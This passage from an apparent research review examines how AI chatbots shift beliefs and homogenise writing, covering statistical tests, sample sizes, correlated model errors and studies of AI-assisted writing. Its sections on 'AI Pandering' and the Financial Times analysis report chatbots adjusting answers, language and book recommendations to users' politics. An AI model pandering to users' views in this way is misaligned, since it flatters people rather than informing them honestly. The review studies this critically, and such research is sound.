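Newer methods turn such reasoning into a test of how many people moved by more than a given amount. Chen and Li build on a procedure that Devin Caughey and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a hypothesis such as "at most 20 of the treated people moved up by more than 10 points", and the analyst makes every assumption that would help the hypothesis survive:

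1. The 20 treated people with the highest ratings are the ones who moved, and the chatbot moved them so far that without it they would have ranked at the very bottom.
2. Everyone else in the treated group moved up by exactly 10 points, so the analyst subtracts 10 from their ratings.
3. If the treated people still rank higher than the controls by more than random assignment would plausibly produce, the hypothesis is false, and more than 20 people moved by more than 10 points.

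The analyst then tries 21, 22 and so on until the data no longer contradict the hypothesis. That number is a lower limit on how many people moved. The method doesn't assume a bell curve and is valid in small samples.

In the standard example, an experiment with 233 schoolteachers, 164 took a course on teaching electric circuits. The original procedure shows, with 90 percent confidence, that the course would improve the knowledge of at least 88 of the 233, or 38 percent. Chen and Li argue that this is too cautious, because it allows for the possibility that all the teachers with large gains were assigned to the treated group by chance. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, and 88 is 54 percent of the treated teachers, so about half of all the teachers would probably benefit.

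The answer also depends on how much weight the test gives to the highest ranks. Kim and colleagues applied four versions of the test to the same data and got minimum shares of teachers who benefited of 21, 34, 50 and 52 percent. An analyst who ran all four and reported only the largest would overstate the evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the four into a single test that corrects for the combination, and it gives a minimum of 50 percent.

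For beliefs, researchers could run the test once in each direction to find the minimum number of people who moved towards the chatbot's position and the minimum number who moved away. If the two camps swapped places, both minimums would still be zero, because the treated and control ratings would look alike.

### Ratings before the conversation

A rating taken before the conversation makes that swap visible. People who began at 3 would still answer 3 in the control group but would answer 7 in the treated group. The estimated effect would be +4 for them and −4 for people who began at 7. Comparing people by their first rating reveals some of the hidden variation, although people with the same first rating can still respond differently.

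Looking at who changed is misleading without a control group, because of regression to the mean. Some people give an unusually high answer on a particular day because of a passing mood or a careless click, and their next answer tends to be lower. In a population with a mean of 5, an SD of 2, and a correlation of 0.9 between first and second answers, people who first answer 9 will average 8.6 the second time, and people who first answer 1 will average 1.4. The gap between them falls from 8 points to 7.2 without any treatment, while the SD stays at 2 because other people's answers drift outwards. In a before-and-after study, the narrower gap would wrongly be attributed to the chatbot.

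In the Canadian election experiment, supporters of Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, rated how likely they were to vote from 0 to 100. After they talked with a pro-Carney chatbot, those who had started below 100 rose by an average of 5.4 points, and those who had started at 100 fell by 1.2. The drop is probably regression to the mean, since people at 100 can only go down and a chatbot is unlikely to discourage its own candidate's most committed voters. Lin and colleagues explain a similar drop in Poland the same way. The same effect probably accounts for some of the 5.4-point rise. Overall, the pro-Carney chatbot raised Carney supporters' voting likelihood by only 0.45 points relative to a chatbot for the rival candidate, which is not distinguishable from zero.

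With a control group in place, the first rating also makes estimates much more precise. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, a model using the first rating, the assigned chatbot and its persuasion strategy accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in final candidate preference. In the American experiment, a similar model accounted for 94 percent. Oka and colleagues and Byambadalai and colleagues extend adjustment for pre-treatment information from averages to whole distributions. For each point on the scale, they use this information to predict each person's chance of scoring at or below it. Han and Wang study experiments that use the information earlier, with a computer redrawing the random assignment until the two groups closely resemble each other on the recorded traits. They prove that this makes estimates of quantile effects more precise.

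### How many people a study needs

Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and each of the two groups has n people. Researchers usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

With n people per group, the standard error of a difference in means, measured in SDs, is √(2/n). Detecting a shift of 0.05 SD therefore takes 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.05², or about 6,300 people per group. The standard error of the log of the ratio of two SDs is √(1/n). A 5 percent rise in the SD changes that log by 0.049, so detecting it takes 2.8² ÷ 0.049², or about 3,300 people per group.

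People can move a lot without changing the SD by as much as 5 percent, even though these figures make the spread look easier to study than the average. Suppose a chatbot's effects have an SD 0.3 times that of the ratings and are unrelated to people's starting views. If ratings on a 100-point scale have an SD of 30, the effects have an SD of 9 points. If the effects also average zero and follow a bell curve, about a third of users move by more than 9 points, up or down. Yet the variance rises by only 9 percent (1 + 0.3² = 1.09), and the SD by 4.4 percent.

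| What the chatbot does | What the study compares | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone up by 0.05 SD | Average rating | 6,300 |
| Raises the SD by 5% | SD of final ratings | 3,300 |
| Moves people at random, effects with an SD of 0.3 | SD of final ratings | 4,200 |
| Moves people at random, effects with an SD of 0.15 | SD of final ratings | 63,000 |
| Draws everyone 30% of the way to the mean | SD of final ratings | 62 |
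| Moves people at random, effects with an SD of 0.3 | SD of each person's change since a first rating | 230 |

Halving the size of the random effects multiplies the required sample by fifteen, because the variance depends on their square. If a model moves everyone 30 percent of the way to the mean, the effects also have an SD of 0.3, but they all narrow the spread, and a study with 62 people per group would detect them. Experiments are therefore far more likely to detect a model pulling people together than one scattering them.

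The table's last row shows a way around this. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the ordinary changes between them have a variance of only 0.2. Random effects add 0.09, which raises the SD of the changes by 20 percent. The comparison assumes that the chatbot's effects are unrelated to the changes people would have made anyway, and that the conversation doesn't make people answer more or less carefully. A positive result would show that the chatbot affects people differently, even if the overall spread of beliefs has hardly changed.

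Some existing experiments are large enough for a useful test of the spread. The second study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had about 8,000 treated participants and 2,000 controls. If ratings were bell-shaped, that would be enough to detect a change in SD of about 5 percent. Each of the eight persuasion strategies had about 1,000 people, which would be enough to detect a change of about 8 percent for a single strategy.

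### Does persuasion move every group alike?

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that information moves people from different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, however far apart they started. If this held exactly for chatbots, a model that argued one side of an issue to everyone would shift all groups by the same amount and leave the partisan gap unchanged.

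At first sight, the election experiments support this, because participants' starting preferences made only a modest difference to the size of the effect. In Canada, participants who talked with one chatbot ended up 10 points apart in candidate preference, on a 100-point scale, from those who talked with its rival. That difference grew by 1.1 points for each standard deviation (SD) that a participant initially leaned towards the Conservative leader, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.7. In the United States, the difference was 2.9 points and grew by 0.8 points per SD towards Donald Trump.

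However, a comparison between two opposing chatbots can hide uneven persuasion. Suppose each chatbot moves the other candidate's supporters by 4 points and has no effect on its own candidate's supporters. The difference between the two chatbots would be 4 points among both Trump supporters and Harris supporters, so the effect would look uniform. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbots did mostly change the preferences of people who favoured the other candidate.

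Their experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics had a proper control group. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalization, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. The difference in size is 9.3 points, with a standard error of about 4.7 because there were only 99 strong opponents. The evidence that opponents were easier to move is therefore borderline.

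Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a larger study, with 6,157 participants and four chatbots that argued against each participant's own view on immigration or the minimum wage. Depending on the chatbot, the conversations raised support for the two liberal policies by 17 to 26 percentage points among opponents and lowered it by 8 to 12 points among supporters. For every chatbot, the effect on opponents was roughly twice as large. The cause is unclear. The chatbots may argue better for liberal positions, people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, at least among those who sign up for paid surveys, or the imbalance may be peculiar to these two issues.

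An older study found that supporters moved more. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had Americans read short messages that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote in favour of a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. The average effects were 3.6 and 1.8 points on a 101-point scale. The effect on strong Republicans was close to zero, about 5 points smaller than on strong Democrats. People also moved 0.05 points more for each additional point of initial support. If nothing else varied, that slope would stretch the distribution of support by about 5 percent. The messages date from late 2022, and reading one differs from talking with a current chatbot.

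Other results are compatible with fairly uniform persuasion but don't establish it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Giving a model information about its user, or training it on such information, increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. If people responded to very different arguments, tailoring should have helped more, unless the models were bad at it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examines warnings that ChatGPT is biased against the user's party. The warnings had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and trust in AI made no detectable difference. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the two groups responded equally. The confidence interval for the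 difference would be more useful because it shows how large a gap is consistent with the data.

These experiments support the first half of Coppock's claim better than the second. None of them shows a large group clearly moving away from the position the chatbot argued for, but several show one group moving about twice as far as another. Most of the subgroup analyses are exploratory, and their results differ on whether opponents or supporters move more.

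Researchers' choice of outcome may explain part of the disagreement. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14,779 British adults talked with a chatbot either about a real petition or about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while behaviour, such as signing, changed mainly among those who had. A ceiling on the attitude scale did not explain the pattern. The same conversations could therefore bring the two groups' opinions closer while widening the difference in what they do.

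## Why does it matter that everyone consults the same model?

When many people misjudge something independently, most of their errors cancel out when their judgments are averaged. If part of each person's error comes from the same chatbot, that part stays in the average however many people there are.

Suppose that using a chatbot shifts each person's belief by an amount nobody can predict, with variance s², and that the shifts of any two people have a correlation of r. For n people, the variance of the total shift is ns² from the individuals plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives

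variance of the average shift = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If r is zero, the variance falls towards zero as n grows, but otherwise it never falls below rs². With a million users and r = 0.01, the errors cancel only as well as those of about 100 independent people. If individual shifts have an SD of 1 point, the average of a million independent shifts would typically be off by 0.001 points. A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to notice between any two users, but it would raise that typical error to 0.1 points, a hundred times as much.

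The shared part could be a slight lean in how the model describes a tax or a war. An experiment with one model measures the effect of that model's lean, but not how much the lean would differ in the next version, because all the participants used the same version. Estimating r would require many models or versions.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Using several companies' chatbots would help if they made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three are equally accurate, averaging them is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between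 chatbots and people, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions.

Multiple-choice tests are more informative here because there are several ways to be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from badly written questions or tempting wrong options, which could mislead people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors.

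*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two large collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by asking a second chatbot.

### Monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that it can do harm even without the rare shock people usually worry about, like a disease that wipes out a field of identical crops. In their model, two firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to either its own ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

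In a made-up example, two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates, one good and two equally bad. Each firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first with probability 50 percent, second with probability 30 percent and last with probability 20 percent. The algorithm's figures are 52, 30 and 18 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the good candidate 82 percent of the time. If each uses its own ranking, the chance is 82.5 percent, because the second firm, judging independently, sometimes corrects the first firm's mistake. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and together do slightly worse than if both had used their own rankings.

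The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the loss in a broader hiring market has a limit and doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The paper leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. Only part of the argument applies to beliefs, since two people can hold the same correct belief without competing for it as they would for a job. But a second opinion still loses much of its value when it comes from the same source as the first.

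Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the same problem from the applicant's side. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, and measure it by

observed rate of failure everywhere ÷ rate expected if failures were independent

If two employers each independently reject 20 percent of applicants, 4 percent of applicants will be rejected by both. If 12 percent are actually rejected by both, the measure is 3, because the actual rate is three times the expected one. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often, and found that sharing training data reliably had this effect. Building on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, so two services built on the same model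 will not necessarily fail the same people. Training only a thin final layer on top of the shared model produced more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the whole model.

The measure also applies when someone checks one chatbot's answer against another's. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6 percent of questions, or 16,000 in a million. Even if 14 of them had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have produced only about six such questions in a million. Part of the gap reflects questions that are hard, and the ratio can't separate difficulty from shared training.

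### How varied are the answers?

Most people ask open-ended questions, and a chatbot could give a thousand users a thousand different accounts of the same subject. The largest study of how much such answers vary, led by the University of Copenhagen, is Wright, Masud and colleagues' *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 200 ways of asking for information from real chatbot conversations, applied each to 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and K-pop, and collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models.

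A language model then split the responses into about 70 million separate claims, and another model grouped claims that implied each other. This avoids a weakness of embeddings, which can rate contradictory sentences as similar. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" have an embedding similarity of 0.94. Wright and colleagues measured diversity with the effective number described earlier, applied to claims instead of opinions.

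Every model produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. The search scored 3,110 for diversity, 18.7 percent more than GPT-5, the most varied model, which scored 2,621. (The university's statement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says that GPT-5 is 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7 percent.) On average, models answering from their training alone scored about 940, and giving them retrieved web pages raised this to about 1,600.

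Diversity has risen since 2023 in three of the four model families, so the gap is closing. Within families, however, larger models tended to produce a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. On country-specific topics, the claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language version for five of eight countries, and matched the local-language version significantly better for none. English-speaking users who ask about another country may therefore all get much the same outsider's account.

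It is less clear that people who switch from search to chatbots will see a narrower range of claims. The search score pools up to 40 pages per topic, but few people read that many. If most users open the top result, they also get nearly the same information. A fair comparison would weight each page by how many people read it, which could reduce or even reverse the gap. The measure also counts a false claim as much as a true one, so a higher score isn't always better. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered with factuality and relevance.

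Part of the narrowness may come from training models to give answers that people, or other models, prefer. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, gave ten open models tasks that people had already done, such as choosing the colour that goes best with a word. They simulated different individuals by varying the prompt or the randomness of the output. No model's answers varied as much as people's, and the versions trained on preferences mostly varied less than those without that training. Colour associations differ greatly from political beliefs, but they have no correct answer, so accuracy can't explain the narrowing.

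Similarity between different companies' models is harder to establish. Earlier research described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that this research compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than a poem and a recipe, whoever wrote them. A stricter comparison removed much, but not all, of the apparent similarity. They also found that responses to the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, did not fall into two clusters as originally reported, and that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

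### Answers fitted to the user

None of those tests gave the model much information about who was asking. In a long conversation, users reveal a lot about their politics, and the model may adjust its answers. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users. A DeepSeek model played five political characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones of voice. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines, without stating their ideology, with either ChatGPT-4o or Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times.

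The chatbots in *AI Pandering* moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, according to the paper's abstract. They also recommended different news sources to different characters. Among authors whose politics the researchers had classified, conservatives made up over 90 percent of Grok's book recommendations to the most conservative character and under 4 percent to the most liberal one.

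ChatGPT's factual answers varied less than its tone and recommendations. After each conversation, the researchers asked it whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It gave a direct "no" to the most conservative characters about 60 to 70 percent of the time, and to centrists and liberals over 85 percent of the time. It rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good in almost every conversation, regardless of the user's politics, and its explanation of global warming showed no political pattern either.

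The agreement rate is hard to interpret because the simulated user judged whether it had persuaded the chatbot. Some of the positions were also easy to accept. One of the populist character's positions, for example, was that people have a right to question official medical claims, and a chatbot can agree with that while insisting that vaccines are safe. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users do.

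They therefore also examined 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat. They scored the user's and the chatbot's language in each from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference between users was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's language. This shows that some adjustment happens outside simulations, at least with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in the data. But repeating a user's vocabulary is normal in conversation and needn't mean accepting the user's opinion. The adjustment is also partial, since a user who spoke only in liberal terms and one who spoke only in conservative terms would be two points apart, but the chatbot's replies to them would differ by only 0.64.

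### A pull towards the middle

The Financial Times published a more reassuring analysis in March 2026. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, data journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that all the main chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. On average, the chatbots still moderated hardliners on both sides even when they had information about the user's politics.

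The analysis used simulated users too. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, each chatbot had several conversations on each of 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Half the simulated users had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs, and half had no political background. The analysis assigned users based on data from the polling company YouGov on which partisans use which chatbot.

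In an article for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch writes that Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final opinion as 80 percent of the user's starting position plus 20 percent of the chatbot's response. Rosen-Birch objects that the research cited to support the 20 percent figure tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and that a conversation between two models may not show how a person would react. He also argues that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. This last objection is weaker because Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew the user's leanings.

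Another problem is that the averaging rule largely determines the conclusion. Averaging people's opinions with a set of answers that are less spread out always reduces the spread. Giving the answers a weight of 2 percent instead of 20 would only make the reduction smaller. The analysis is therefore useful evidence that chatbots' answers are more moderate than many Americans' opinions, but it assumes, rather than shows, that people move towards those answers.

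The pandering audit and the Financial Times analysis are compatible because a chatbot can adjust to its users and still be more moderate than they are. The WildChat slope of 0.32 suggests that this is true of language.

### From answers to beliefs

The same 80/20 rule shows why the degree of adjustment matters. In the made-up population, half the users start at 3 and half at 7, with an SD of 2.

| Chatbot's position | Where users end up | Mean | SD |
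|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 3.4 and 6.6 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 8 for everyone | 4 and 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 for users at 3, 6 for users at 7 | 3.2 and 6.8 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 for users at 3, 7 for users at 7 | 3 and 7 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 1 for users at 3, 9 for users at 7 | 2.6 and 7.4 | 5 | 2.4 |

Giving every user the same answer pulls their opinions together, wherever on the scale that answer lies. Answers that match each user's opinion leave the spread unchanged, and answers that exaggerate each user's opinion widen it. Matching answers can also keep the spread wider than it would otherwise have been, even though they change no one's mind. If users would otherwise have read the same newspaper article and moved to 3.4 and 6.6, the SD would have fallen to 1.6, but with the chatbot it stays at 2.

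Adjustment also changes which errors cancel. Suppose again that individual shifts have an SD of 1 point. If the model's errors for any two users have a correlation of 0.01, the population average will typically be off by 0.1 points, but the gap between two large, equal camps will hardly change, because both camps shift by about the same amount. If the model instead errs in opposite directions for the two camps, so that the correlation is 0.01 within each camp and −0.01 between them, the errors cancel in the population average, but the gap will typically be off by 0.2 points.

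All these results depend on how people respond, which tests of a chatbot's answers can't measure. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone that the right position is 8. Users at 7 trust it and move halfway, to 7.5, while users at 3 dismiss it as biased and stay where they are. The SD rises from 2 to 2.25, so a uniform answer has pushed the two groups apart. People may also ignore a flattering answer, or become more confident without changing their position. To find out which of these happens, researchers need experiments that measure people's own writing and attitudes.

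## Do people who write with the same assistant end up saying the same things?

People who write with the same AI assistant usually produce texts that are somewhat more alike than those of people who write alone. The size of the effect depends largely on whether the assistant supplies ideas or only helps with the wording. Researchers have hardly tested whether the writers' beliefs also become more alike.

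### Better stories, less variety

The first experiments appeared in 2023 and 2024. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) asked people to write opinion essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. Some wrote alone, some with suggestions from a basic language model, and some with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model trained further on people's feedback. The writers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. The essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another and less varied in vocabulary and content.

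In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' short stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than stories by people working alone, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with the model's ideas also resembled each other more.

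*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found a similar effect in brainstorming. According to the summary in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas, but ChatGPT suggested similar ideas to different users.

An assistant can raise the average quality of people's writing while narrowing the range of ideas. Suppose ten writers have ten different ideas, which readers would rate 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and an assistant offers all of them the same additional idea, rated 7. The six writers whose own ideas rate below 7 switch to it. The average rating rises from 5.5 to 7.6 and nobody does worse, but the six weakest ideas disappear, leaving only five different ideas among the ten writers.

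No individual writer has a reason to refuse the assistant's help. A writer whose score rises from 4 to 7 with that help doesn't see that five other people have handed in the same thing. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

### Ideas and wording

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) separated help with ideas from help with wording. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, for metaphors about four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room. Each answer had the form "It feels like ... This is because ..." One group worked alone. Another received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing anything. The rest thought of their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered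 five explanations for it.

Dong and Yakura measured variety by calculating how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the other metaphors about the same experience in the same group. Higher similarity means less variety.

| Help from GPT-4o | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

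Ready-made metaphors clearly made the results more alike, while help with explanations had no detectable effect on the metaphors. But when Dong and Yakura analysed the metaphors and explanations together, similarity rose in both AI groups. They conclude that GPT-4o pushed people towards a common style without narrowing their ideas. That may be right, but an explanation also gives a reason, and the embeddings don't show whether people converged on the same phrases or the same reasons. Shared reasons would matter much more for research on beliefs.

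It is less certain whether AI ideas also eliminated the greater variety of the non-native speakers' metaphors. In the table, the gap between the two language groups shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but a direct test of whether it had changed was inconclusive (p = 0.28).

A separate panel of 351 people rated the answers from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. The model's ideas raised ratings for aptness and quality of explanation by 3 to 4 points for both native and non-native speakers. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by 4.8 points among native speakers but did not change clearly among non-native speakers. The native speakers' gain was 7.5 points at the 10th percentile and 4.5 at the 90th, so the weakest work benefited most, as in the ten-writer example.

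*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared using ChatGPT for editing with using it for drafting. The 379 participants could write a short essay or story alone for $3, or with ChatGPT for a randomly chosen payment between $1.50 and $4.50. ChatGPT only polished the text for some participants and wrote the first draft for others. Drafting help reduced the variety across writers. People were willing to give up $0.85 of their pay for it, although it left them less satisfied with the result. Because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, part of the fall in variety could reflect who chose it.

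### One person in a chain of machines

In some workflows, the model does nearly everything and a person contributes at a single point. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed short stories along chains of six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, a different person did each step. In others, GPT-4 Turbo did everything, or people did only the planning, only the drafting, only the reviewing or only the revising. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of stories from the same prompt and the same type of chain.

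All-human chains scored 0.53 for diversity, and all-AI chains scored 0.19. But readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.4 for the human stories. Two AI chains separately produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as a way to make up for losing his daughter.

The final stories had a diversity score of 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned and 0.28 when they wrote the draft. (One sentence in the paper gives the 0.40 figure for reviewing, but the other results show that it belongs to revising.) When people only reviewed, the score was 0.21, indistinguishable from that of the all-AI chains. Reviewers could suggest changes but not make them, and the model barely acted on their suggestions.

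Stories with a human plan and stories with a human draft started out about equally diverse. The model's revisions then removed roughly twice as much of that diversity from the stories with a human draft as from those with a human plan, perhaps because a plan fixes the events of a story and the model mostly changed the wording. In the all-AI chains, paraphrasing made up 44 percent of the changes the researchers coded. People deleted or transformed parts of the plot more often than the model did.

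Li, Hu and colleagues recommend human planning because they think it adds diversity while keeping the creativity of AI stories. The evidence that it keeps the creativity is weak. With 24 human-planned chains, the creativity ratings did not differ significantly from those of either the all-AI or the all-human stories. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and Wright and colleagues found that the range of models' claims has mostly widened since 2023, so the gap between people and newer models may be smaller.

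Stories also became less varied when only people edited them, with diversity falling by 0.11 between the first draft and the final version. In one case, a draft had drifted from the prompt, which was about an AI, to a story about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person brought it back to the prompt, and readers rated the new version as much more creative. Editing itself causes some convergence, so an experiment needs an all-human comparison to show how much the model adds.

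### Indian and American writers

Variety can fall because people within each group become more alike or because the groups move closer together. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied both in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed. On average, these suggestions made up 53 percent of that group's text in India and 42 percent in the United States.

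The average embedding similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 SDs. Similarity rose less within each country, by 0.26 SDs among Indians and 0.33 SDs among Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers in the other who had none, to see which group's writing had shifted. The suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 SDs, and American texts closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12 SDs. They also reduced a statistical model's accuracy at identifying a text's country from 90.6 to 83.5 percent overall, and from 82.9 to 60 percent for the emails, which mention no dish or festival that would reveal where the writer is from.

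These results are less precise than the paper's p-values imply. The main comparison treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations, but the texts come from only 118 people, and each text appears in dozens of pairs. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a repeat of the study could easily find a noticeably larger or smaller effect.

The suggestions seem to have changed how people described things more than what they chose to describe. For Indian participants, GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). Sushi, a frequent first suggestion for food, appeared in three Indian essays with suggestions and in none without. Descriptions of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, were less detailed with suggestions and tended to mention sweets, gifts and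 family gatherings rather than the worship and religious background often covered without them. This difference does not show that the writers had become less religious, so inferring other beliefs directly from AI-assisted text would be unwise.

### When variety survives

One possible remedy is to give people more than one assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had participants write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. One group wrote alone, a second used either Claude or ChatGPT, and a third used both in complementary roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

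A language model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers averaged the similarity between points. This measures what people say more directly than comparing whole texts. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but very small. It was likely small in part because the researchers told the assistants to keep each message under 50 words and to offer suggestions, not solutions.

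Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair preserved more diversity than the single assistant, but their direct comparison was not significant (p = 0.065), so the result is at most a promising hint. Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because the pair differed from the single assistant in both the number of models and the roles they played. The analysis covers 247 of the 419 people recruited, since the others failed an attention check or wrote too little. Both kinds of help raised essay scores by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale, but the scores came from GPT-5.2, the same model as the ChatGPT assistant.

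The wording of a request can matter as much as the number of assistants. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, each under three different instructions. The students didn't work with the model themselves, so the results apply to people who paste in an essay and hand in the output unchanged. GPT-5 scored every version from 1 to 5 on several features, and the researchers compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

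Differences in cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) nearly vanished. After a simple request for improvement, the average score of the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07, and that of the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The variance in depth of argument fell by about half with instructions to improve the essay or rewrite it in the model's own way, but rose by 89 percent with instructions to strengthen the argument and include counterarguments and rebuttals. The variance in perspective plurality (the number of viewpoints in an essay and how well it integrates them) rose by 30 and 46 percent under the two looser instructions and hardly changed under the detailed one.

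Inoshita and colleagues call these increases diversification, but a wider range of scores doesn't mean students are making more varied points. If the model added the same two counterarguments to half of the essays, the scores for viewpoints would spread out while the content became more alike. The original essays also averaged only 1.62 for viewpoints, near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for scores to differ. The fall in variance for cohesion is easier to interpret, and few teachers would object to it.

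### Four decades of conference papers

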